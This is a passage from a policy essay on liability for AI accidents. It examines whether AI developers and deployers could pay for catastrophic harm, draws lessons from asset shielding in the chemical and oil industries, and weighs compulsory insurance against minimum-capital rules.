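One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the arrangement would make sense if liability were no concern. It clearly would for a start-up that buys access to a model on standard terms. It would not for a rich company that routes a dangerous service through a firm with no staff, or for a deployer that borrows heavily to pay a dividend just before it launches a risky agent.

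Victims receive the same 0.85% of their losses whether the liability was deliberately shifted to a weak firm or the liable firm is an ordinary start-up with little money. But courts are more likely to hold a company's owners liable if the shifting was deliberate. Deliberate shifting should also become more common as liability rises, because it saves more money, while an ordinary start-up lacks money regardless of the liability rules.

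A firm that starts out with too few assets to cover a large loss can later choose to stay that way. Van 't Veld and colleagues argue that a firm which might be judgment-proof serves its shareholders best by paying out spare cash at once, since any cash it kept would be lost in an accident. A successful AI deployer could do this every year and never build up the assets to pay for the harm it might cause.

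## Which AI firms could pay for a catastrophe

A liability cap does the most damage when the firm it protects could have paid for the accident and the firm left with the loss cannot. The invented example assumes this by giving the protected firm $60 billion and the other firm $15 million. Real firms vary much more widely, and it is harder to measure how much victims could collect from them.

### Trout's $20 billion test

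In December 2025, Trout asked whether each of the leading AI firms could pay if a court unexpectedly held it liable for $20 billion. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, run to the low billions, and Trout estimates that no company has obtained more than $20 billion in coverage by combining several. Trout does not forecast what an AI accident would cost.

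Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pass the test easily. Each had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of hundreds of billions of dollars, and Trout thinks it extremely unlikely that another $20 billion of liability would make any of them insolvent.

Many start-ups would be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Most of what they own is algorithms, know-how and reputation, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Their staff can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements. In mid-2025 the French developer Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion. A $20 billion liability would have been more than 600 years of its revenue and over three times its valuation.

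Trout was unsure whether OpenAI or Anthropic could have paid. Either might have raised the money from investors, but investors might instead have rushed to sell, and the company could then have gone bankrupt without fully compensating victims.

Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and the article recommends making developers insure against catastrophes. But AIUC did not fund the research, and an insurer would have little reason to promote the finding that the largest firms could pay $20 billion by themselves. The bigger problem is that the company figures date from mid-2025. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but the company took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026.

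### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's October 2026 filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. That loss is much larger than the amount of cash the company lost. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to accounting adjustments on convertible instruments, which did not take cash out of the company.

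A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can convert the loan into shares worth $1 billion. If the company becomes more valuable and its share price triples, the note is worth $3 billion. A company that reports its notes at current value then has to record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no money.

Converting the notes into shares even helps accident victims. Noteholders are creditors and would compete with victims for the company's assets in a bankruptcy, while shareholders get nothing until creditors have been paid in full. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the notes as effectively already converted.

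Anthropic's business roughly breaks even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports operating losses of $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter. But Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Its cash is a better measure of what it could pay. Tully puts cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, Blake puts cash at $112.4 billion, and Mowshowitz gives $131 billion on hand. The figures probably differ because they count different things. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity by the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That total includes a credit line, which lenders might refuse to honour after a catastrophe.

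In November, Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The company may not have received all of it, because its filing also allowed existing shareholders to sell shares. Still, Anthropic probably had access to around $200 billion by the end of the month, ten times the liability in Trout's test.

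### Valuation, cash and rented computers

Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it mostly reflects profits that investors expect in the future, which victims can't collect today.

A high valuation can still help victims indirectly. A company worth $1.5 trillion could raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth little more than 1% of the business. And if a company reorganises in an American bankruptcy instead of closing, its creditors can receive shares in the surviving business. Both options depend on investors having confidence in the company after the accident. If the $1.5 trillion company's value fell by 90%, to $150 billion, few investors would put in $100 billion that went straight to the victims.

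Victims also could not collect much hardware from Anthropic. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026, because it rents most of its computing power. The rented chips belong to suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon, so a court cannot sell them to pay Anthropic's debts.

The rental contracts also create claims on Anthropic's money that would compete with those of catastrophe victims. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments had reached $895.4 billion by early November, spread over many years.

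Suppose an accident drove away Anthropic's customers and left it owing victims $100 billion, and it entered bankruptcy with $200 billion in cash. If the victims were its only creditors, they would be paid in full. If its computing suppliers also claimed the full $441 billion, the victims would get 37 cents on the dollar. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller, because they would normally have to subtract what they could earn by renting the capacity to someone else. But the accident might also have reduced demand for that capacity.

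Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres itself. This turns cash into equipment that victims could in principle seize, but if the company borrows against the chips, the lender is paid first. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, and damages claims after a large accident can take years to resolve.

### OpenAI, xAI and smaller developers

OpenAI is harder to judge because it has not published its accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, obtained audited figures showing a loss of about $38.5 billion in 2025. A large part was again non-cash, this time linked to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, reports an operating loss of $20.9 billion and year-end assets of just over $50 billion, about half of it cash. At that point, a $20 billion liability would have taken most of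 OpenAI's cash, so Trout was right to be unsure.

Investors have since put in far more. OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in early 2026, and by November it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But OpenAI spends much faster than Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second.

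If the whole funding round arrived in cash, and the first quarter's loss was similar to the second's, OpenAI would have had about $115 billion at the end of September. This is a rough upper estimate because investors often pay in stages and the company may have spent more on equipment. It suggests OpenAI could pay $20 billion, which is less than it lost in the previous two quarters combined. But OpenAI depends on new investment in a way that Anthropic currently does not. If an accident frightened investors away, OpenAI could spend much of its remaining money before the courts decided how much it owed.

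Trout considered xAI less exposed than other start-ups, partly because Elon Musk backs it. Limited liability weakens that argument, because victims could not normally force Musk to pay, though he might choose to rescue the company. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a share sale in June 2026. If xAI's liabilities sit in a separate subsidiary, limited liability would also make it hard for victims to reach that money.

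Smaller developers have probably grown a good deal since mid-2025, when Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million and Imbue less than $10 million. Even if Mistral's revenue had grown tenfold since then, it would be only $300 million a year. A developer of that size could pay for a serious accident, but not for the $2 billion one in the example without help from its investors.

| Firm | Valuation | Revenue | Funds or assets | Could it pay $20 billion? |
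|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon (mid-2025) | Low trillions each | Hundreds of billions a year | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Yes |
| Anthropic (late 2026) | $1.5 trillion | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | $146.6 billion in September, including a credit line, before the share sale | Yes |
| OpenAI (late 2026) | $1.25 trillion sought | $10 billion in the third quarter | At most about $115 billion (rough estimate) | Probably |
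| Mistral (mid-2025) | About $6 billion | About $30 million a year | Below its valuation, in all likelihood | No |
| Deployer in the example | – | – | $15 million | No |

### The deployers

Deployers include some of the richest companies in the world. JPMorgan Chase has more than $300 billion of shareholders' equity, more than Anthropic has in cash. But most businesses are small, and anyone with a credit card can buy access to a model.

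Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months, with more than 1,900 of them paying over $1 million and about 250 paying over $10 million. The deployer in the example pays $2 million a year, so it would be among the largest 1,900 or so. About 10,000 customers paid between $100,000 and $1 million. If they are on the standard terms, the cap limits what each could recover from Anthropic to an amount in that same range, however large the accident.

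These figures measure customers' spending, which is a poor guide to their assets. A large hospital group may spend little because it is only trying out a model, while a start-up may spend most of its money on one. The start-up is the greater worry because its product depends on the model and it has little else with which to pay damages.

### What insurance adds

Insurance could make up for a deployer's lack of assets, but policies for small businesses have low limits. In the United States, a typical general liability policy pays up to $1 million per accident and $2 million a year. It covers bodily injury and property damage, so it may not pay when a faulty agent only costs other companies money.

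According to Trout, insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI accidents that have happened so far, such as a chatbot giving false information. Few of these policies mention AI, so coverage could be disputed, though courts tend to read ambiguous policies in favour of the customer.

Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only those other wrongs, and the third applies to policies for defective products and completed work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of such templates and warns that they could become a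 second generation of forms. Because the exclusions are optional, the number of templates does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

The exclusions matter most for ordinary accidents, because policies already left out much of what could cause a catastrophe. Trout expects policies to exclude warlike acts and nuclear or radiological harm, as well as the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer might try to use the war exclusion to reject claims over an AI-assisted cyberattack by a foreign state.

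Developers have trouble buying enough cover too. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for model providers. He says they cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The article also reports that people disagreed about the size of one company's policy, but all agreed that it fell far short of covering a series of multibillion-dollar claims.

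Insurance works because only a few customers claim at the same time. A house fire in Ohio does not cause one in Texas, so an insurer can promise far more than it could pay at once. American property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to pay out. Trout estimates that these insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total, so their surplus would cover only 2% to 4% of it. But one flawed AI model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim in the same week.

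The surplus also has to back policies for homes, cars and hurricanes, so insurers cannot commit it all to AI. The $100 billion event in AIUC's scenario would use up about 9% of the surplus if insurers covered the whole loss. LawAI notes that highly volatile losses force insurers to hold more capital, which limits how much other cover they can sell.

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also says that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). A prospectus warning is weak evidence by itself,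 but this one fits what Trout and Kalinich say about the market.

Insurance for AI risks may grow. Semafor reports that insurers struggled to price cyber risk in the 2010s, when they had little past data, and suffered large losses. They responded by charging more, covering less and building better models. The AI insurance market could develop the same way, though the cyber market shows that insurers can expand cover for everyday incidents while narrowing it for the worst ones.

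### Three bands of harm

Possible losses fall into three bands when compared with these means. In the lowest band, the deployer can pay. In the middle band, the deployer cannot pay but the developer can. In the highest band, the two cannot pay even together. The table applies these bands to the example, assuming that victims can sue only the deployer.

| Band | Harm | Victims collect if a $2 million cap applies | Victims collect if the deployer has full recourse |
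|---|---|---|---|
| Within the deployer's means | $10 million | 100% | 100% |
| Beyond the deployer's means but within the developer's | $2 billion | 0.85% | 100% |
| Beyond everyone's means | $200 billion | Less than 0.01% | 30% |

When the harm is $10 million, the contract decides which firm pays, but the victims receive the same amount either way. The deployer bears the cost of its own accidents, so it has the right incentive to prevent them or to pay more for a safer model. A contract can turn full payment into almost none only in the middle band, where one firm could pay for the whole harm and the other could pay for almost none of it.

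The cap costs victims even more in dollars when the harm is $200 billion, because it puts the developer's entire $60 billion out of reach. But in practice, contracts should matter less for disasters of that size, because the most frightening ones, such as an engineered pandemic, would injure people, who could often sue the developer directly. The main exception is a vast outage that causes only economic loss. Even if courts struck down every cap, victims in the highest band would recover only part of their losses.

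The boundaries depend on which firms are in the chain. With Anthropic as the developer, the middle band could reach $100 billion or more. With a developer like Mistral, it might end at a few billion, or well below that if the company had already spent its investors' money. A $2 billion accident could therefore be in the middle band for one model and in the highest for another. If the deployer were a large bank, the accident would be in the lowest band.

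Insurance also moves the boundaries. If the deployer in the example bought $10 million of cover, the lowest band would extend from $15 million to $25 million. If that policy excluded AI, the band would still end at $15 million, and an accident costing $20 million would fall in the middle band.

### Are the leading developers judgment-proof too?

Some scholars think the distinction between rich developers and poor deployers is misleading, because an AI catastrophe could bankrupt both. According to Trout, Weil treats judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the frontier AI industry, and so did Trout's earlier work. Trout reports being surprised to conclude that it is not the main distortion.

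The case for Weil's view is that the harm could be much larger than the $20 billion insurers could pay. Anthropic's filing says that advanced AI developed or used without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A severe pandemic costs trillions of dollars, more than any developer has.

In Shavell's model, limited assets could weaken even Anthropic's incentive to take care. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, and spending $300 million a year on precautions would halve that chance. The precautions would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year, which is more than they cost. But a developer with $200 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by only $100 million a year, so it would not spend the money.

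The company's valuation changes that calculation because shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion if the disaster also destroyed the business. Halving the risk would then be worth $750 million a year to them, so they would pay for the care even though victims could never collect anything close to $1.5 trillion. Trout criticises the standard model for leaving out such future profits. But future profits give the developer little reason to limit the damage from an accident that would end the company anyway.

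Trout's main objection is that fear of liability may have little influence on these firms either way. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. This is an intuition, not evidence, but firms do face pressure against taking care. Anthropic warns investors that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position. A delay that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost $15 billion, twenty times the $750 million a year that the care in this example is worth to its shareholders.

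The largest developers can pay for accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars, so shifting the loss to a deployer that can't pay can remove their incentive to prevent those accidents. Weil is right that they are judgment-proof for trillion-dollar disasters, and most of that harm would go uncompensated even if the developer were fully liable.

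## How firms in hazardous industries have shielded their assets

Chemical and oil companies have faced liabilities larger than their assets for decades, so they provide evidence of how firms respond that the AI industry is too new to offer. Some have used asset shielding, which means arranging ownership, debt or contracts so that victims cannot collect from valuable assets. They have put dangerous plants into subsidiaries, left dangerous work to small independent firms, and used contracts to decide in advance who would pay for an accident.

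Most AI deployers are independent customers of the developer, so the closest comparisons to an AI contract chain come from research on independent firms and on contracts. Subsidiaries are a more distant comparison, but research on them provides the best evidence that shielding assets leads firms to take less care.

### Subsidiaries and toxic waste

A parent company that puts a risky plant into a subsidiary can normally lose only what it invested there. America's Superfund law of 1980 weakened that protection for toxic waste by making the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even if the site has closed. The average cleanup of a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million, and a few claims have reached billions.

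Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's plant. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while others held it liable only if it had abused the company form. The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*. According to Hopkins (1999), even a parent that tightly controls its subsidiary is now liable only if it abused the company form or if its own agents ran the polluting plant on its behalf.

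The ruling gave parent companies more protection in about half the country and changed little in the rest, where courts already applied the narrow rule. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They took federal data on toxic emissions from 1994 to 2003 for plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies, and compared the change in pollution at plants whose parent gained protection with the change at plants whose parent already had it. They concentrated on waste released into the ground because that is Superfund's main target.

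Ground pollution rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the others. Akey and Appel found no such rise at plants without a parent company, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation. Output and employment barely changed at the plants with protected parents, but these plants became 15–17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that cut pollution, such as by modifying equipment. Most of the extra pollution came from financially weak subsidiaries. Shavell's theory would predict this, because a parent gains nothing from the protection if its subsidiary can pay for its own cleanups.

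In an earlier draft, Akey and Appel (2018) found no robust evidence that parent companies had moved polluting work from one plant to another, which would have left total pollution unchanged.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, and the 5–9% figure is a change relative to the average of a logarithm, not a change in pounds. The comparison uses only eleven appeals courts, and lawyers disagree about how to classify them. Hopkins lists the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, among the courts that had held parents broadly liable. Akey and Appel put it in their comparison group. If Hopkins is right, some of the comparison plants' parents gained protection too, and the true effect is probably larger than estimated. The result held when Akey and Appel left out each court in turn.

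Other research on subsidiaries fits this picture but is easier to explain in other ways. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023) argue in *Managing risk in corporate groups* that groups put more of their units into separate subsidiaries in countries where courts rarely make a parent company pay. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one more layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, but companies with dirtier plants may already have had more reason to add layers.

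### Small firms and slow diseases

A large company can also stop doing dangerous work itself and buy from a small independent firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, asked whether American companies had done this as liability for occupational disease grew in the early 1970s. They studied hazards that make people ill many years after exposure. A small firm could expose workers to such a hazard for a decade, pay out its profits and close before anyone fell ill.

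Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to test whether the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 was linked to these risks. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb similarly found that where employees' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, firms were more likely to outsource stages of production and small firms produced more. Ringleb worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

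A count of small firms is indirect evidence, because it does not show that a particular large company closed a hazardous process or that victims later went unpaid. Small firms can also multiply because outsourcing is cheaper, new technology suits them or regulators treat them more leniently. The 20% estimate is surprisingly high, given that most small companies handle nothing very dangerous. Neither study measured how carefully the small firms worked, something Judson Boomhower later measured for oil and gas wells in Texas.

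Petrochemical plants are a more direct example of companies giving up control to avoid liability. Brooks's 2002 study, *Liability and organizational choice*, describes James Rebitzer's research on contract workers at these plants. The rules on employers' liability encouraged the big companies to leave the training and supervision of some workers to contractors. This may have protected the companies in court, but it left safety to contractors who were often less capable.

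### Oil companies that took shipping back

Brooks's own evidence suggests the opposite. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly raised liability for spills and let states set their own rules. Most coastal states put no limit on liability. President George H. W. Bush and many in the industry feared that the major oil companies would stop carrying oil and leave it to small shipowners with few assets.

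To see whether that happened, Brooks obtained records from the Army Corps of Engineers on crude oil shipped between American ports from 1982 to 1996. Brooks compared the amount that about 20 of the largest oil companies carried themselves with the amount that independent operators carried. The share carried by the large companies more than doubled.

| Year | Large companies' share of crude oil shipments | Large companies' share of the American tanker fleet |
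|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1993 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 66.7% | 42% |

Brooks compared the United States with Britain, where liability rules had been similar and changed little in 1990. The large companies' tanker shipments within Britain rose 12% that year and fell back the next. Their shipments within the United States rose 114% and stayed far above the old level. Brooks also checked whether independent shipowners had left the American market and forced the oil companies to step in. Most had stayed, and their prices rose only temporarily, mainly because of the Gulf War.

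Brooks uses a numerical example to show when an oil company loses more from the carelessness of a contractor with few assets than it saves from the contractor's inability to pay. An accident does 1,000 of harm, the contractor has 500, and proper care lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Using the contractor is cheaper only if the oil company has less than a 70% chance of having to pay what the contractor can't. If the harm doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to 57%. Greater potential harm can therefore lead a company to do dangerous work itself, even if the chance of being sued stays the same.

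Oil companies had good reason to expect victims or the public to blame them for a contractor's spill. The federal law made ship owners and operators liable but not cargo owners, but several states made cargo owners liable too. A New York court made an oil broker pay for a cleanup even though the broker had never owned the oil. A representative of Chevron's shipping business told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to reduce the risk.

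The timing is a weakness in the study. President Bush signed the law in August 1990, but the 62.2% share is for the whole year. If the large companies had carried 29% of the oil until August, they would have had to carry more than 100% of it afterwards to reach that figure, so the shift must have started earlier. Companies may have anticipated the law, or they may have already been responding to the *Exxon Valdez* disaster and new state laws. Their share of shipments also doubled in a year when their share of the fleet did not grow, which is odd. Brooks attributes the slower change in the fleet to the cost of buying and selling ships, but a change in how operators reported their voyages could also explain part of the jump in shipments.

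Alaskan oil made up about 65% of the shipments, and a handful of companies produced most of it, so the national figures may reflect only a few decisions.

Oil companies kept shielding their assets after they took shipping back. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that did not reveal the parent. Exxon's shipping company became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Others sold their ships or rewrote contracts to push liability onto independent owners. Subsidiaries whose parents had limited liability therefore carried some of the oil that Brooks counts as carried by the large companies.

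Tankers and barges spilled less than 1.4 million gallons in every year from 1991 to 1996, compared with at least 1.9 million in every year of the 1980s. Companies that ran their own ships may have been more careful, but the law also led to stricter inspections and safer ships, and Brooks does not separate these causes.

Ringleb and Wiggins could be right about disease and Brooks about oil. An oil spill is visible at once, and investigators can quickly trace the oil to its owner. A worker's cancer may appear decades after exposure, when it is hard to prove which substance caused it and the small firm that employed the worker has closed. A large company therefore has much more reason to expect that a contractor will take the blame for the cancer than for the spill.

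### The Deepwater Horizon contracts

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP was drilling the well. Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, and Halliburton had cemented the well.

BP's contracts with Transocean and Halliburton divided the risks by where they arose, regardless of who was at fault. BP agreed to cover claims for pollution from below the surface of the water, even if the contractor had been grossly negligent. Transocean accepted responsibility for spills of the rig's fuel and other liquids, for its crew, and for the rig. Halliburton took on similar risks for its employees and equipment.

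After the spill, BP argued that courts should not enforce a promise to pay for someone else's gross negligence. In January 2012, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana mostly rejected that argument against Transocean in *In re Oil Spill* (2012). Judge Carl Barbier ruled the same way for Halliburton five days later.

| Cost | Who bears it under the contracts | Would the court enforce this? |
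|---|---|---|
| Compensation to outsiders for oil from the well | BP | Yes, even if the contractor was grossly negligent |
| Punitive damages against a contractor | BP | No |
| Clean Water Act penalties on a contractor | BP | No |
| Harm to Transocean's crew and the loss of its rig | Transocean | Transocean accepted this |

Judge Barbier explained that punitive damages and penalties exist to punish and deter, which they cannot do if someone else pays them. He left open whether fraud or a serious breach of contract would cancel BP's promises.

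Barbier gave several reasons for enforcing BP's promise to indemnify Transocean for ordinary compensation. Both were sophisticated companies with roughly equal bargaining power. Each had accepted some risks, so Transocean could easily have lost its own rig and crew through a grossly careless act. And the indemnity took nothing away from the victims, a condition the Oil Pollution Act also sets for allowing indemnities.

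Barbier contrasted an indemnity with a release, in which one party gives up its own claims against the other. Courts normally won't enforce a release for gross negligence, because the injured party would otherwise get nothing. Although Barbier was applying maritime law, an AI developer's liability cap is a partial release, so his reasoning is consistent with the limits many American states put on such caps.

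Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012) reported that BP might have to compensate fishermen, hotel owners and others by itself. It largely had to do so. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *In re Oil Spill* reports that in 2014 Judge Barbier found BP, Transocean and Halliburton liable for the spill and BP grossly negligent. He put 67% of the blame on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton. BP's total costs reached about $65 billion by 2018. Transocean agreed to pay $1.4 billion in federal civil and criminal penalties, and Halliburton agreed to pay about $1.1 billion to settle most of the private claims against it.

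These contracts left the loss with the firm best able to pay it. BP was worth $133 billion on the stock market in 2011 and Transocean $16 billion. A 30% share of BP's $65 billion bill would have been nearly $20 billion, more than Transocean was worth. This comparison is rough because the bill included penalties and costs that were BP's alone. Nuclear liability law similarly leaves suppliers with little of the loss by placing claims on the plant's operator.

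One accident can't show whether the indemnities made the contractors less careful. Transocean still had a rig, a crew and its reputation to lose, and it could not pass on fines or punitive damages.

Oil contracts have sometimes favoured the larger firm. Louisiana's legislature voided some indemnities in oil and gas contracts because it believed that oil companies were using their bargaining power against contractors. That law did not apply to BP's contract with Transocean for the Deepwater Horizon, which was governed by maritime law.

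### What carries over to AI

It made commercial sense for BP to promise to take the larger risk, because a rig owner earns a daily fee that is tiny compared with the cost of a blowout, while the oil company keeps the profit from the well. An AI developer can make the same argument about its own modest fees. But the loss in the Gulf fell on one of the richest companies in the world, while the loss in the invented AI example falls on a deployer that has $15 million.

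The reciprocal promises that reassured Barbier are also weaker in AI contracts. An accident that triggered BP's indemnity was also likely to destroy Transocean's rig. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, the developer's model still works, and the contract puts none of the developer's property at risk. The developer may lose customers, but only if they blame the model and not the hospital.

Brooks's findings suggest that a rich developer will avoid weak customers when victims could probably sue the developer itself. In America, developers should therefore worry most about careless customers in medicine, transport and other work where people get hurt, and less about customers whose mistakes would mainly interrupt other companies' business.

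A developer would also find it harder to do what the oil companies did. They bought a single service, shipping, from a limited number of operators, and they could inspect a tanker before hiring it or run their own. A developer sells to thousands of customers in every kind of business. It cannot take over its customers' hospitals and car-rental firms, though it could refuse to sell for the most dangerous uses or offer those services itself.

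The long delay that helped small chemical firms escape liability matters less in a sudden AI catastrophe, because victims would know about the harm while the deployer still existed. But lawsuits are slow. Barbier's ruling on fault came more than four years after the explosion, and a small deployer could run out of money much sooner. Harm from a downloaded model may also be hard to trace.

Akey and Appel's result applies most directly to a rich company that puts its AI business into a thinly funded subsidiary. The parent controls the subsidiary's budget, so it can cut safety spending when its own liability falls. A developer does not control an independent deployer's budget, and the deployer would have little reason to take care regardless of the developer's liability. The study also concerns routine pollution, which companies can adjust gradually. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, they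 get far less feedback about whether they have cut safety spending too much.

AI developers whose customers reach the model through the developer's servers have control that cargo owners lacked. They can watch for dangerous use, change the model for everyone at once, or cut a customer off within minutes, whereas an oil company could not take over the steering of a hired tanker in a storm. A developer that releases its model for download gives up nearly all of this control.

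The law can discourage firms from using such control. In a 1972 case, an American court let a claim proceed against Standard Oil over its contractors' carelessness, largely because the company had given them safety manuals and so appeared to control their training. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company is similarly better protected from liability if it stays out of its subsidiary's pollution decisions. If courts applied the same approach to AI, a developer that trained its customers and supervised their riskiest projects could become liable for their mistakes. A developer that did neither would avoid that liability, but it could still face claims that its model was defective or that it had been careless in releasing it.

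## Compulsory insurance, minimum capital and bonds

A deployer with $15 million has no reason to insure against a $2 billion accident, but the law could forbid it to operate without insurance. Governments already require drivers, builders, banks, companies that transport hazardous waste and others to hold insurance, capital or a bond before they do something risky. These rules are called financial responsibility requirements. California, for example, requires manufacturers that test self-driving cars on its public roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages.

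These rules help victims collect what they are owed. But because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people, Shavell thinks the better reason for the rules is that they can make firms more careful. One survey of American tort cases found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers.

### Insurance or capital?

Suppose the law requires the deployer in the example to insure fully against the $2 billion accident. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $40 million a year if the deployer takes no care and $20 million if it does. If the insurer can check whether the deployer takes care, the deployer can spend $6 million on care to save $20 million on its premium. It then has the same reason to take care as a firm that could pay the whole $2 billion itself.

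If the insurer can't check whether the deployer has spent the $6 million, it has to charge the same premium either way. The deployer then gains nothing by spending the money, because the insurer will pay for the accident. The insurer expects this and charges $40 million. Victims would still receive full compensation, but the accident would be twice as likely as it should be.

Insurance can even make a careful firm careless. A deployer with $610 million would save $6.1 million a year by taking care, slightly more than the $6 million it would spend. If the law made it insure the rest of the $2 billion, the premium would be at least $14 million, which would leave it with less than $600 million to lose. Care would then save it less than $6 million a year, so it would stop taking care unless the insurer could check. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. It affects few firms in the example,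 because the premium is small compared with the assets of any firm that would take care without insurance.

A capital requirement works without anyone checking the firm's precautions. A deployer with at least $600 million of reachable assets would take care under strict liability, but if it had only that much, victims of a $2 billion accident would collect just $600 million from it.

| Rule | Does the deployer take care? | Deployer's yearly cost | Victims collect |
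|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $0.3 million | $15 million |
| Full insurance, insurer can check care | Yes | $26 million | $2 billion |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot check care | No | $40 million | $2 billion |
| $600 million of capital | Yes | $12 million, plus the cost of raising the capital | $600 million |

Raising the capital could be expensive. If investors wanted a return three percentage points a year higher than the $600 million earned in safe assets, holding it would cost $18 million a year. The deployer's total cost would then be $30 million, more than the cost of full insurance when the insurer can check.

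Either rule would force the deployer out of business if it earns only $1 million a year from the system. Society would be better off, since the system's expected harm is far more than $1 million a year. But if the system earned $30 million a year before the cost of care and accidents, it would be worth running, because care and the remaining harm cost $26 million. A $600 million capital requirement would still exclude a deployer that has $15 million and can't raise more. An insurance requirement might also exclude it if the whole premium were due in advance, although a firm that can borrow against its future income avoids that problem.

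Because of such exclusions, Shavell finds that the best capital requirement is always lower than the harm. A firm with slightly less than $2 billion behaves almost as well as one that can pay in full, so society loses more by banning it than by letting it operate. He also finds that compulsory insurance is better than minimum capital if insurers can observe care, but that either may be better if they can't. Both kinds of requirement tend to do more harm than good when the only victims are customers who can judge the risk, so the case for them is strongest when an accident would hurt strangers.

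The law can get the deployer to take care without requiring full cover. If the insurer can check whether the deployer is taking care, assets and cover totalling $600 million are enough. With a $100 million policy, care would save the insurer only $1 million a year, so neither the insurer nor the deployer would want to pay $6 million for it.

### When the firm can limit the damage

Shavell's model covers precautions that make an accident less likely. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) adapts it to precautions that make an accident less severe, and its results support stricter rules.

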